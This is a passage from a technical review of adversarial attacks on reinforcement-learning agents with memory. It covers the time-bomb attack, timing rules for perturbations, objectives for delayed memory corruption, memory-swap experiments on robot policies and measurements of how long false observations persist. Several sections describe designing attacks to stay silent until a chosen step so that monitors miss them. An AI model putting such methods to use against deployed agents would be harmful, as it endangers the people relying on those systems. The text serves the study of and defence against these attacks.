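Early in training, the network's recurrent weights are so small that Ger and Barak treat them as zero. The network pushes the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target. If the push is σ per unit of distance, with σ negative, the eigenvalues of the coupled system are 1 ± √σ, and their magnitude √(1 + |σ|) is always above 1. Take σ = −0.1, and suppose the mass is at rest on the target when a single false observation places it one unit away. The network responds with one push of 0.1, which starts an oscillation that grows by about 5% per step. The mass is more than one unit from the target 26 steps after the false observation, even though the network never stored the false reading. Later in training, the network learned to infer the velocity from successive positions, which requires memory, and the coupled system became stable,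 so in this task memory makes the effect of a false observation fade.

The Jacobian is exact only for very small differences in systems that respond smoothly. An Atari agent chooses among a few buttons, so most small changes in its memory leave the action unchanged, while a slightly larger one switches it to a different button. The same routes exist in such an agent, but experimenters have to find them by comparing runs rather than by multiplying matrices.

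### The time-bomb attack

The time-bomb attack, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one perturbed observation to change an action several steps later. In their motivating example, an attacker wants an autonomous truck carrying explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, which gives the attacker time to get away.

The attacker first records 500 episodes of an agent's play and uses them to train a sequence-to-sequence model, which predicts the agent's next ten actions from its past observations, past actions and current observation. The predictions were 82% accurate on Space Invaders and 97% accurate on Pong. To attack the action at lag n, the attacker computes which pixel changes in the observation at step t would most alter the model's prediction for step t+n, adds those changes, and leaves every later observation clean. Zhao and colleagues computed the changes with the standard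 methods FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD, which takes many smaller ones. The attack succeeds if the agent's action at t+n changes.

They trained agents with three algorithms, DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN). For the time-bomb tests, the model learned from a DQN agent, and the perturbations it produced then went to A2C and Rainbow agents. The limit on each pixel was ε = 0.3, and each success rate is an average over 20 runs. The peer-reviewed version, which Zhao and colleagues presented at a 2020 workshop on dependable systems, gives the rates for lags 0 to 9:

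| Game and victim | Method | Success at lag 0 | Average for lags 1–9 | Range for lags 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | PGD | 68% | 65% | 50–76% |
| Pong, A2C | FGSM | 61% | 62% | 52–70% |
| Pong, Rainbow | PGD | 62% | 14% | 6–28% |
| Pong, Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 16% | 10–26% |
| Space Invaders, A2C | PGD | 70% | 84% | 79–89% |
| Space Invaders, A2C | FGSM | 89% | 79% | 77–83% |
| Space Invaders, Rainbow | PGD | 93% | 74% | 48–89% |
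| Space Invaders, Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 9% | 4–16% |

The attack's success rate passed 70% for some combinations of agent and game at ε = 0.3, but was consistently above 70% for all of them only when ε exceeded 0.7. To show that the attack is imperceptible, Zhao and colleagues print a Pong frame in which no pixel changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.3 allows changes thirty times as large.

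The paper mentions no recurrent layer in any victim. The LSTMs it describes belong to the attacker's model, and the only memory it discusses for the victims is a possible stack of recent frames. If the victims stacked four frames, as the original Deep Q-Network did, the altered frame left their input after lag 3. PGD changed the A2C agents' actions about as often at lags 4 to 9 as at lags 1 to 3 (66% against 63% on Pong, and 84% in both ranges on Space Invaders). A feed-forward agent could show this pattern only if the perturbation had changed the state of the environment. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation, that the perturbation puts the agent on a different trajectory from step t+1 and the agent acts differently at t+n because it is in a different situation.

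That explanation also weakens the claim that the attacker controls the timing. Once two games have diverged, their actions differ at many steps anyway. Two players pressing one of six buttons at random would differ 83% of the time, which is close to the A2C rates on Space Invaders. The evidence for timing would be better if a perturbation aimed at lag 5 changed the action at lag 5 more often than at lags 4 and 6, or more often than random noise of the same size did. Zhao and colleagues report neither comparison.

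In the experiments described earlier, crafted perturbations lowered the score about as much as noise did. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, crafted perturbations changed more of the agent's actions than Gaussian noise of equal size but did not reduce its reward more than the noise did. A changed action is therefore weak evidence of harm, and a delayed change must be compared with the effect of noise before it counts as evidence of a designed effect.

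### When the action at the attacked step does not change

In a recurrent agent, matching actions in the paired runs can rule out the environment as the origin of a delay. Suppose the perturbation changes h_t, but the agent takes the same action at step t as in the clean run. The environment started the step in the same state, received the same action and drew the same random numbers, so s_{t+1} and the next observation are the same in both runs. The same reasoning applies to every later step as long as the actions match.

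Everything outside the agent is identical in the two runs until the actions first differ, at step t+k. The policy uses the same weights and random numbers in both runs, so only the hidden state, the agent's memory, can have caused that difference. From step t+k on, the environment may carry the difference too.

The argument relies on three conditions:

- Everything that can hold a trace of the altered observation has to count as memory. A stack of frames, a filter that smooths sensor readings and a low-level motor controller can each hold one outside the recurrent network.
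- The random numbers have to match step by step. If the agent and the simulator draw from one shared stream, a single extra draw in the perturbed run shifts all the later ones.
- The actions have to be exactly equal. This is easy to check with buttons, but an agent that sets motor torques will change them slightly after almost any perturbation, and the example of the mass on a line shows how a slight change can grow.

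An experimenter can enforce the third condition by making the perturbed agent carry out the clean run's action at step t while it keeps its altered hidden state. If the agent feeds its previous action into memory, it should then receive the action it carried out. The override prevents the altered memory from affecting the environment at step t, so a later failure must start from that memory.

If the perturbed observation changes the action at step t and nobody overrides that action, the later failure could have come through either the agent's memory or the environment.

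### Swapping the hidden state or the environment

A simulator allows a more general test. The experimenter pauses the paired runs at the same step after the attack, then continues from all four combinations of the two environment states and two hidden states.

| Environment | Hidden state | What the continuation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Whether the saved state reproduces the clean run |
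| Perturbed | Perturbed | Whether the saved state reproduces the failure |
| Perturbed | Clean | Whether the changed environment is enough to cause the failure |
| Clean | Perturbed | Whether the changed memory is enough to cause the failure |

Whether memory or the environment carries the delay depends on when the swap happens. The hospital robot that misread a sign carries its error in memory until it reaches the first corridor. Restoring its clean hidden state before the turn prevents the mistake, but restoring it afterward doesn't return the robot to the right corridor. To find where the failure began, the swap has to come before the first changed action. Later swaps show what keeps the failure going. Both mixed runs can fail if a difference in either memory or the environment is enough to cause the failure, and both can succeed if it requires the two differences together.

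Mixed runs can also give misleading results. A hidden state often encodes the agent's location, so a clean hidden state in a perturbed environment may encode the wrong location. The agent can then fail because of this mismatch rather than the attack. Swapping in a hidden state from another clean run, chosen so that the agent is as far from the encoded location as in the mixed run, measures the harm from a mismatch alone.

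Two studies have restored the environment and kept the hidden state, though with useful memories rather than corrupted ones. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. After an agent had arrived, they copied its LSTM state into a second agent and placed that agent at the start. The second agent reached the goal far more efficiently than it did without the transplant, and it skipped detours that the first had taken. Everything else was the same, so the improvement can only come from memory.

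These LSTM agents also used very old observations. At each step, Wijmans and colleagues reset the hidden state to zeros and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, success fell to nearly 0%, and performance did not level off until k reached about 1,000. They did not insert a false observation to test whether its effect would last as long.

Li and colleagues made a similar transplant within a single policy. Their GRU agent explored a 10-by-10 maze through a 3-by-3 window and kept its hidden state when it returned to the start. With an empty memory, the agent typically took about 250 steps to settle on its best route. When they restarted the maze with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled, this fell to about 50 steps.

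They then randomised parts of the transplanted state. A statistical analysis had identified the directions in the hidden state that correlated most with the shape of the agent's route. Randomising all the other directions left the typical time at about 50 steps, while randomising only those few brought it back to about 250. The distance d_k between hidden states is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, because a corrupted state can be far from the clean one in directions that don't affect the policy, or close to it but wrong in the few that do.

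### Replaying recorded observations

Replay needs only a recording, whereas swaps require a simulator that can save and restore its complete state. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, two copies of the agent receive the same recorded observations, except that the experimenter alters one observation for one copy. Neither copy's actions reach the environment, so A is zero in the equations for the joint state. Any difference that remains at lag k has therefore survived in memory.

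At each step, the experimenter can also record the action each copy would have taken. If the actions differ, the first difference shows that memory alone was enough to change a decision. After that, the replay no longer matches what would have happened, because a different action would have led to different observations.

To check for this problem, Li and colleagues started a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states and fed each one the same recorded loop of observations for 1,000 steps. The states settled into many different repeating cycles, which also shows that a difference in memory can survive a long run of identical observations, although random hidden states may lie much further apart than a single bad observation could push them. Most of the cycles produced actions that did not match the recorded ones, so in a live environment the agent would have left the recorded path. Li and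 colleagues kept only the cycles whose actions all matched.

Replay also leaves out the environment's effect on the difference. A later view of the sign might have corrected the hospital robot, and an unstable environment might have turned a slight error into a crash. A small difference under replay therefore does not guarantee a small difference in use, as an example from Ger and Barak shows. They trained a network on random inputs to copy the outputs of another network that already controlled the mass. As the copying error fell, the loss measured with the copy controlling the mass rose to a sharp peak before it came down. Over all of training, the copying error fell by about one order of magnitude and the control loss by four.

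### Replacing a robot's history

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, applied a memory swap to robot policies running in closed loop. In their main task, a simulated robot takes a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same tray. The candidate trays are empty by then, so the robot can identify the right one only from memory, not from the camera image.

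The experimenters tested two policies that store their history explicitly rather than in an LSTM or GRU state. Mem-0 uses a bank of past observations, and BridgeVLA++ uses a history tape. At a preset event in an episode, the experimenters froze the current input and everything else outside the memory. They then replaced the stored history with that of a donor episode in which the block had come from a different tray, or, as a control, with the robot's own history, and let the robot continue.

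BridgeVLA++ succeeded in 48 of 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47 of 48 when their own histories were restored. With the donor's history, both policies failed in all 48 continuations and headed for the donor's tray every time. Since the environment and the current input were the same at the moment of the swap, the error must have begun in memory. Zhang and colleagues also cleared Mem-0's bank in some runs to check that the content of the history mattered and not just the disruption. Mem-0 moved towards the donor's tray 58 percentage points more often with the donor's history than with a cleared bank when they intervened early, and 67 points more often when they intervened late.

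The false history sometimes took time to affect the robot's movements. After the early intervention on Mem-0, the robot's first movements favoured neither tray in any run, but all 24 continuations with each history later committed to the tray that history encoded. When the intervention came later, as the robot grasped the block, 21 of 24 first movements with each history already pointed to the encoded tray. A test of the early intervention that measured only the first movements would therefore have missed the memory's effect on the final choice of tray.

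In a different task, in which the robot had to swap two blocks among three trays, Zhang and colleagues gave Mem-0 two different histories with the same current input. The movements differed in all 24 pairs, but the robot chose the same tray within each pair. A corrupted memory can change an agent's movements without changing its final decision, so tests have to measure both.

Another experiment restored memory after a fault but left the environment as it was. Mem-0's memory bank holds 30 recent observations and an "anchor", a 4,096-byte record that the policy stores when the bank begins to fill. During the block-swapping task, the experimenters wiped the bank, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored the original anchor. The robot succeeded in 26 of 36 episodes without a fault, 6 of 36 with the fault and no repair, and 20 of 36 with the anchor restored, so the missing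 anchor accounts for most of the loss. Rebuilding the whole bank also gave 20 of 36, which suggests that the remaining gap probably comes from the environment, through what the robot did to the blocks during the fault.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a false memory can redirect a working policy without any visible sign at first. They replaced or wiped whole histories, so their results do not show that one altered observation could do the same. The effect of a false memory was harder to demonstrate on a physical two-armed robot, where a different random seed changed the arm's joint angles by 0.067 radians on average, compared with 0.008 for a different memory. Runs that began with identical saved commands did not reliably move in the same direction, so they could not be matched as they were in the simulator.

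## How attackers choose the step and the perturbation

An attacker who can alter only a few observations has to choose which steps to attack and what to change at each one. Most published methods choose steps based on the agent's current decision or on the damage a wrong action would do within a few steps. Tests of these methods have mainly used agents that have no recurrent memory and read only the current state or a stack of recent frames.

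### Timing rules that score the current decision

Lin and colleagues write both choices as one optimisation problem. Over an episode of L steps, the attacker picks the switches b_t and the perturbations δ_t that minimise the agent's expected return:

min R(s_1 + b_1δ_1, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L), where each b_t is 0 or 1 and Σ b_t ≤ Γ.

Without the limit Γ there are 2^L ways to set the switches, and each perturbation can change all the later states. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so they replace it with a rule that the attacker applies one step at a time. The rule scores the gap between the agent's most and least favoured actions:

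c(s_t) = max_a π(a | s_t) − min_a π(a | s_t).

The attacker perturbs the observation whenever c(s_t) is at least a threshold β. A higher β means fewer attacked steps, but it does not fix their number in advance as Γ would. The attacker tries to make the agent take its least favoured action, changing each pixel by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score is based on the idea that the more strongly a well-trained agent prefers one action, the more reward it would lose by taking a wrong one. In the Pong example, the gap is large when the ball is close to the paddle and small when it is far away.

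The attacked agents played Atari games and were trained with DQN or with A3C, which learns a policy directly. Each agent took the last four images as input. On average, the attack needed to perturb 25% of the steps to be as effective as perturbing every step. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

A DQN agent estimates the value of each action rather than a probability, so the attacker first converts the values into probabilities with a softmax function. This makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. If an agent has two actions whose values differ by 0.2, their probabilities differ by 0.10. Multiplying every reward in the game by ten raises that gap to 0.76 without changing the agent's best action. A value of β that works in one game may therefore not work in another with a different reward scale.

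Kos and Song instead applied the threshold to the agent's estimate of future reward, using 1.4 in Pong, and changed each pixel by only 0.001. In another experiment, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it for the next nine. This worked as well as computing one for every frame, so a perturbation can remain effective on frames other than its own. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) uses a third rule, perturbing only frames where the policy's uncertainty about its action is below a threshold, for much the same reason as the preference gap.

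### Predicting or learning the damage

An agent can strongly prefer one action even when the choice matters little. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that choosing steps by the preference gap in the car-racing simulator TORCS led to attacks on straight stretches, where the agent earns the most reward, although the car was easier to crash near a corner.

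Their critical point attack estimates the damage directly. The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses the model to simulate the next M steps, once with the agent's own actions and once for each sequence of wrong actions that perturbations could induce in the first N steps. A function T, which the attacker designs for the task, measures how dangerous a state is. In TORCS it is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The score is

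|T(s′_{t+M}) − T(s_{t+M})|,

where s′ is the simulated state under attack, and the attacker acts if the score exceeds a threshold.

The attack on TORCS uses N = 1 and M = 3, because a wrong steering angle usually takes a couple of steps to have a visible effect. In one example, the attacker perturbs step 64 because the model predicts serious danger at step 67. The model identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, and the attacks usually ended in a collision or loss of control. A single perturbed observation therefore causes a delayed failure, but the delay comes from the car's motion, since the perturbation changes the steering immediately.

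Their second method, the antagonist attack, does not use the function T. The attacker trains a second agent, whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, this antagonist decides whether to attack and which wrong action to induce. The total number of attacks is capped. The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to cause a large drop in reward. A dash means Sun and colleagues report no result.

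| Task | Victim | Critical point | Antagonist | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | A3C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | DDPG; A3C for the preference gap | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Inverted Pendulum | PPO | – | 2 | – |
| Hopper | PPO | – | 1 | – |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | – | 5 | – |
| Walker2d | PPO | – | 3 | – |

The Atari counts are for a single ball or life. In Pong, two attacked steps make the paddle miss one ball, so losing all 21 points would take about 42. The advantage over the preference-gap attack is also smaller than Lin and colleagues' 25% suggests. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, that attack needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can make the agent take any chosen action, and they state no limit ε on the perturbation, so their counts show how few wrong actions can cause a failure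 but not how small a perturbation would be enough.

Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also learn when to attack, in continuous-control tasks. Their Tentative Frame Attack uses a fixed method to perturb frames and trains only the choice of which frames to attack. They report that it does more damage than attacking every frame. Skipping frames could not help an attacker who chose every perturbation optimally, because that attacker could always choose a perturbation of zero. Some of the fixed method's perturbations therefore probably helped the victim or undid damage from earlier ones.

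*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) optimises which components of the observation to change, rather than which steps to attack. In its motivating example, a wheeled robot still reached its goal when the attacker spread the perturbation evenly over all its sensor readings, but ran into hazards and failed when the attacker concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front of it. The victim's policy depends only on the current state.

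*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores each perturbation by its advantage, an estimate of how much more it harms the victim's future return than a typical perturbation in that state would. A transformer generates the perturbations, using the attacker's earlier perturbations over several lengths of history. On Atari games, simulated control tasks and Google's football simulator, the method outperformed the earlier reward-based attack by about 3%. The threat model limits the size of each perturbation but not the number of attacked steps. The attacker has a memory, but the training loss compares the victim's current action with a recorded one, so it does not target anything stored in the victim.

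### The same rules against a recurrent agent

An attacker can apply the preference gap to an LSTM agent by computing it from π(a | h_t) instead of π(a | s_t). This should still work where the current observation largely determines the action. But the agent's memory is most vulnerable when it is storing information, and the agent may have no decision to make at that step. In the T-maze, for example, the agent walks forward at the cue regardless of what the cue shows.

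The agent is about as certain of "forward" at the cue as anywhere else in the corridor, so no threshold on the preference gap would single out the cue. Even if the attacker struck there, the perturbation would push the agent towards its least favoured action, perhaps turning back, rather than alter the direction it stores. A value threshold is even less suitable because it favours steps long after the agent has stored the cue. If a correct turn earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the value of the agent's position is 0.67 at the cue, 40 steps before the junction, and rises to about 1 at the junction.

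The critical point attack would also miss the cue. It simulates replacing the agent's actions, and one wrong step in the corridor does very little harm. Looking 40 steps ahead instead of three would not help, because the simulated agent would still remember the correct direction. To identify the cue as the step to attack, the attacker would have to simulate how a false observation changes the agent's hidden state.

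The antagonist has a better chance of discovering that the cue is important, because its reward includes losses that come much later. But it chooses which wrong action to induce rather than which false memory to write, so it could discover this only if a perturbation that forces a wrong step also happened to corrupt the stored direction. It also observes only the current state, which doesn't show which direction the victim has stored.

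These predictions follow from how the rules work, and experiments on recurrent agents could prove them wrong. Kos and Song may already have run such an experiment, but they describe the input as a 42-by-42 greyscale frame and do not say whether the agent stacked frames or had a recurrent layer. It must have had one or the other to play Pong well. Pong requires a memory of only a few frames, though, so the results are weak evidence about a cue that the agent sees once.

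None of this protects the agent at the junction, where forcing a wrong turn is simpler than corrupting its memory 40 steps earlier. The earlier attack matters if the attacker can reach only early observations, or if a monitor checks only observations near important decisions.

### An objective for delayed effects

To attack memory deliberately, the attacker would choose a step t and a perturbation δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, to maximise

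D(π(· | h_{t+k}), π(· | h̃_{t+k})).

Here h and h̃ are the hidden states of the paired runs, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. An attacker who wants one particular wrong action would instead maximise that action's probability at step t+k. To keep the attack silent until then, the attacker can subtract a penalty for any change in the action distribution at steps t to t+k−1.

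The perturbation changes h̃_t, which changes h̃_{t+1}, and so on. If the later observations stay fixed, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in δ as a product:

∂D/∂δ = (∂D/∂h̃_{t+k}) · J_{t+k} · … · J_{t+1} · (∂h̃_t/∂δ), with J_j = ∂h̃_j/∂h̃_{j−1}.

Backpropagation through time, the method used to train recurrent networks, can also show how each earlier observation affects a later decision. If the attacker has a recording of an episode, one backward pass from a chosen decision gives the gradient for every earlier observation. The attacker could then use the size of the gradient at each step to choose when to perturb. In the T-maze, the gradient would be large at the cue and small in the corridor, where the input gate is shut. Wang and colleagues use a related measure, recall density, to study which past observations a trained agent relies on.

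No published attack on an LSTM or GRU reinforcement-learning agent appears to optimise this objective. The time-bomb attack targets a later action but does not take gradients through the victim's memory. An attacker that learns to minimise the victim's total reward could exploit that memory without an explicit objective for doing so. LSTM policies were trained against such an attacker in 2021, but it perturbs every observation, so its success would not show the effect of perturbing a single one.

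### The closest attack on LSTM networks

The closest match comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) attacks LSTM networks that make a new prediction at every step, such as a hospital patient's risk of death, a building's electricity use, or a steering angle from camera images. The attacker wants the network to output a chosen sequence of wrong predictions, and can change each input only as it arrives. The attacker chooses each perturbation to minimise the loss at the current step plus the expected losses over the next K steps, including those that arise through the hidden state.

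The future inputs are unknown, so they compared four kinds of attacker:

- The greedy attacker considers only the current prediction.
- The clairvoyant attacker knows all the future inputs, which is impossible in practice.
- The predictive attacker forecasts the future inputs with a second network.
- The IID attacker uses randomly chosen past inputs in place of a forecast.

At the largest ε that Joe and colleagues tested on each task, the predictive attacker produced the intended output 38% more often than the greedy one and came within 2% of the clairvoyant one. The IID attacker reached 93% of the predictive attacker's performance. They conclude that accounting for the hidden state matters a great deal, even when the guessed inputs are wrong. In a linear recurrent unit, an attack based on wrong guesses could still work because the difference that a perturbation leaves in the state does not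 depend on the later inputs.

They also describe a time-window objective, in which the attacker tries to cause wrong outputs during a chosen interval and correct ones at all other times, so that the attack goes unnoticed while someone is watching. This is similar to the delayed objective with its penalty for early changes, but the attacker may perturb every input, including those inside the window, so the results can't show that one early perturbation would be enough. The sequences were also only 20 to 50 steps long.

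### Why the objective is hard to optimise

The first obstacle is the product of matrices in the gradient. If each matrix shrinks differences, the gradient vanishes as k grows. In a linear memory a tiny gradient means a tiny effect, but in a gated memory the effect can still be large. The one-unit GRU with resting points at +0.96 and −0.96 is an extreme case. When the unit rests at +0.96, the derivative of its value 40 steps later with respect to the current observation is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An attacker who relied on that gradient would miss that a single observation of −4 switches the unit permanently to −0.96.

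The same example shows why a large gradient can also mislead. The derivative is very large only in a narrow range around the observation that separates recovery from switching. Beyond that range, changing the observation further has almost no effect on the final state. Such sensitive regions are common in chaotic networks, and a gradient computed for the clean run may poorly predict the effect of a perturbation of realistic size.

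A second difficulty is that h̃_{t+k} depends on observations the attacker hasn't seen yet. Joe and colleagues found that looking further ahead helped until K exceeded the range over which the second network could predict the inputs, after which the attack got worse. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with their enchanting attack, which tries to lure an Atari agent into a chosen state H steps later. The attacker predicts future frames, plans a sequence of actions, and perturbs each frame to induce the next action. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. That attacker could also replan after every step, which an attacker limited to a single perturbation can't do.

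In practice, the attacker may not see an observation before perturbing it. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) considers an attacker who needs time to process data and emit a signal, and so must prepare each perturbation using only earlier inputs.

The third difficulty is that an agent's actions affect its later observations. Joe and colleagues' victims have no such feedback. For example, their steering network received the same recorded images whatever angle it predicted. For an agent, the gradient would also have to pass through the environment. Most games and physical systems provide no such gradient, and a choice among a few buttons has no useful derivative either.

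A silent attack partly avoids this problem. As long as the agent's actions match those of the paired clean run, its later observations match too, so the attacker only has to predict what would have happened without the attack and can compute the gradient through the memory alone. The penalty for changing earlier actions therefore makes the attack easier to compute as well as harder to notice. The penalty also rules out many perturbations, and if every change in memory slightly changes the action, a completely silent attack may not exist.

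### What the attacker gains from the hidden state

The gradient also depends on the hidden state at the attacked step. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use that state to compute each perturbation as the input arrives. Their attacker defines a function V(h) that falls as the network approaches the correct classification, and picks the small input change that raises V fastest from the current state:

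d = α · sign(∇_h V(h)ᵀ ∇_x f(h, x)),

where f is the network's update, x the input and α the size of the change.

In one demonstration, a GRU with two units classified sine waves by which of two periods they had. With α = 0.15, the attack took the network from more than 95% confidence in the correct class to more than 99% in the wrong one. This attack perturbs the whole sequence, but Deka and colleagues also derive a sufficient condition for the clean and perturbed states to keep moving apart after the perturbations stop. For a simple tanh network, the condition requires each unit's feedback to itself to outweigh the influence of all the other units. Each unit's value stays between −1 and 1, so the states can't separate indefinitely, and the condition can hold only for part of a run.

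A perturbation computed for the wrong hidden state can be useless. The observation of −4 that switches the one-unit GRU from +0.96 barely moves it if it is already at −0.96. Because the update is deterministic, an attacker who has the network's weights and has seen every observation since the start of the episode can run a copy of the network to obtain the hidden state, without reading it from the agent directly. If the agent also feeds its actions into its memory, the attacker needs to have seen those too.

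An attacker who arrives in the middle of an episode has to guess the copy's starting state. If the memory forgets its starting state, the copy converges to the victim's state as both process the same observations. The error in the guess fades no faster than the effect of a false observation, so a memory with retention factors near 1 can keep it for hundreds of steps. An attacker who reaches the T-maze agent after the cue may never learn which direction it has stored, because nothing in the corridor reveals it.

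An attacker without the victim's weights has to train a substitute agent and find a perturbation that affects both agents' memories in the same way. Huang and colleagues showed that perturbations often transfer between feed-forward agents when the aim is to change the current action. A delayed attack also depends on how the agents store the past, and two recurrent agents can store it differently even if they choose the same actions. One agent might remember a cue for 40 steps, while the other turns towards the correct side of the corridor as soon as it sees the cue and then follows the wall.

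## How long the effect lasts in trained agents

A delayed attack can work only if the victim's memory retains the false observation for long enough. The gate equations allow retention for anywhere from one step to the rest of the episode. How long a particular agent retains the observation depends on its training, so it has to be measured. The few existing measurements differ in what they perturb, from a single frame to the whole hidden state, and in how long they track the effect, from 20 to 1,000 steps.

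### One noisy frame

The most direct measurements come from Wang and colleagues. They trained agents on two versions of each of ten small video games, one in which every frame shows all that the agent needs and one in which part of the game is hidden. They tested seven kinds of memory, including a GRU, an LRU and a transformer, but not an LSTM. Most agents learned with PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning in which the network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action.

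They replayed recorded episodes with noise in one frame, as described earlier, and compared the relative values of the actions at later steps:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the mean of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′.

An agent's choice can change only if A changes, because subtracting the mean removes any shift common to all the actions' values. For example, if an agent values two actions at 5.0 and 4.9 and a bad frame lowers both by 1, it still picks the first.

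The longest lags in the paper are for an LRU agent on CartPole. A noisy frame 50 or 100 steps in the past still shifted the relative values of the actions enough to change which one the agent selected. The LRU agents scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on every version of CartPole, so poor training does not explain the effect.

The version of the game determines how bad such a long effect is. In the fully visible version, the current frame shows the cart, the pole and their speeds, so nothing from 100 steps ago should matter. In the hidden version, the agent sees the positions only at the start and must then work them out by adding up the speeds. A false speed reading should shift its estimate for the rest of the episode, because no later frame shows the positions. An agent that trusted the reading would be using its memory correctly. For this reason, Wang and colleagues highlight results from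 fully visible games, though they report similar results from partially hidden ones.

Most of the evidence is plots of example episodes. These are replays, so they show that the agent's decisions changed but not whether it lost points. In CartPole, for example, a single push in the wrong direction can be harmless if the next push corrects it.

There is less evidence for a GRU. In a GRU agent trained with PPO, a method that learns action probabilities directly, a noisy frame early in an episode changed the action probabilities later. A PPO agent with an LRU and a DQN agent with a linear transformer gave similar results.

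The linear transformer has no retention factor. It adds each new input to a running sum without shrinking what is already there, and its output is a weighted average over all its past inputs. If the weights are similar, one abnormal frame makes up a tenth of the average after ten frames and a hundredth after a hundred. Its influence halves each time the number of frames doubles, so the effect has no fixed half-life. An abnormal frame with an unusually large weight would take longer to dilute.

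### Genuine frames in the wrong order

A noisy frame passes through a convolutional image network before it reaches the memory. That network was not trained on noise like this and may produce extreme values, which could cause part of any lasting effect. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by shuffling the first few frames of each recording, so that the image network could process every frame normally and only the order was wrong.

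The shuffled openings also changed later decisions in LRU agents on BattleShip and MineSweeper, so a disturbance can last in an LRU even when every frame looks normal. Because the experiment altered several steps at once, it is weaker evidence about the effect of a single observation.

In the same test on CartPole, the shuffling also affected a transformer, which has no recurrent state. A lasting effect therefore doesn't require recurrence, but a transformer with a fixed window keeps the bad input only until that input leaves the window.

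### Recall density and value smearing

Adding noise to one frame tests one moment in one episode. To measure how much agents rely on old observations in general, Wang and colleagues introduced recall density. For an episode that ends at step n, the share of influence that belongs to the observation at step t is

δ_Q(t) = Σ_a ‖∇_{o_t} Q(ŝ_n, a)‖₁ / Σ_i Σ_a ‖∇_{o_i} Q(ŝ_n, a)‖₁,

where ŝ_n is the output of the memory at step n. The gradient ∇_{o_t} Q measures how much the final value would change if each pixel of the old frame changed slightly. The numerator adds up these sensitivities over all pixels and actions, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over all the frames in the episode, so the shares sum to 1. A second version replaces Q with the action probabilities. Because episodes differ in length, Wang and colleagues place each frame on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end)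 before averaging over episodes.

A hypothetical example shows how the measure relates to retention. Suppose an episode has 100 frames, and each frame's influence is multiplied by a constant factor at every step. The oldest two-thirds of the frames then account for 3% of the total influence if the factor is 0.9, and 55% if it is 0.99.

Wang and colleagues found that the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant effect on the final values in every fully visible game and with every memory model. They call this value smearing. The last frame of such a game contains everything the agent needs, so it should have nearly all the influence. The agents could easily have avoided smearing, because their networks included a connection that bypasses the memory and carries the current frame directly to the policy.

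Wang and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0 so that an LRU agent on CartPole had to predict only the next reward. Its values still depended on old frames, so smearing does not come from the difficulty of predicting distant rewards. Smearing also appeared in PPO agents and, on the three games tested, in DQN agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents overfit to the episodes their own policy produces. In those episodes, earlier frames are a fairly reliable guide to the present, and relying on them does no harm until one of them is false.

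They present smearing as the cause of state contamination. This is plausible, since an agent that ignored old frames could not be harmed by a bad one. But every type of agent they trained showed smearing, so they had no comparison group without it.

Recall density also can't be converted into a half-life. It measures shares of influence, so multiplying every gradient by a thousand doesn't change it. Its scale from 0 to 1 shows a frame's position as a fraction of the episode, not the lag in steps. A frame one-third of the way through is 20 steps old at the end of a 30-step episode, but 2,000 steps old at the end of a 3,000-step game of Breakout. The gradient also describes tiny changes around the clean run, whereas a frame of noise is a large change.

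### Recovery in agents that repeat a task

Li and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion about recurrent agents. They trained agents that used a plain recurrent network, a GRU or Mamba on mazes and Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. As in the maze experiments described earlier, each agent played the same level several times in a row and kept its hidden state between attempts. After a few attempts, the agent settled on a route and repeated it, and its hidden state traced the same closed loop each time.

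They describe these loops as limit cycles, which are repeating paths that pull nearby states back towards them. To test this, they ran paired simulations, disturbed one of them very slightly at step t, and tracked the distance δ between the two joint states of agent and environment. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average growth rate of that distance over K steps:

λ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} log(δ_{t+k+1} / δ_{t+k}).

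λ is negative if the runs came together on average and positive if they moved apart. With K = 1,000, λ was consistently negative for GRU agents on mazes and on the Procgen game Jumper, and for Mamba agents on Jumper. It was positive for untrained networks with random weights. Training therefore made the memory less sensitive to tiny disturbances, at least in these tasks.

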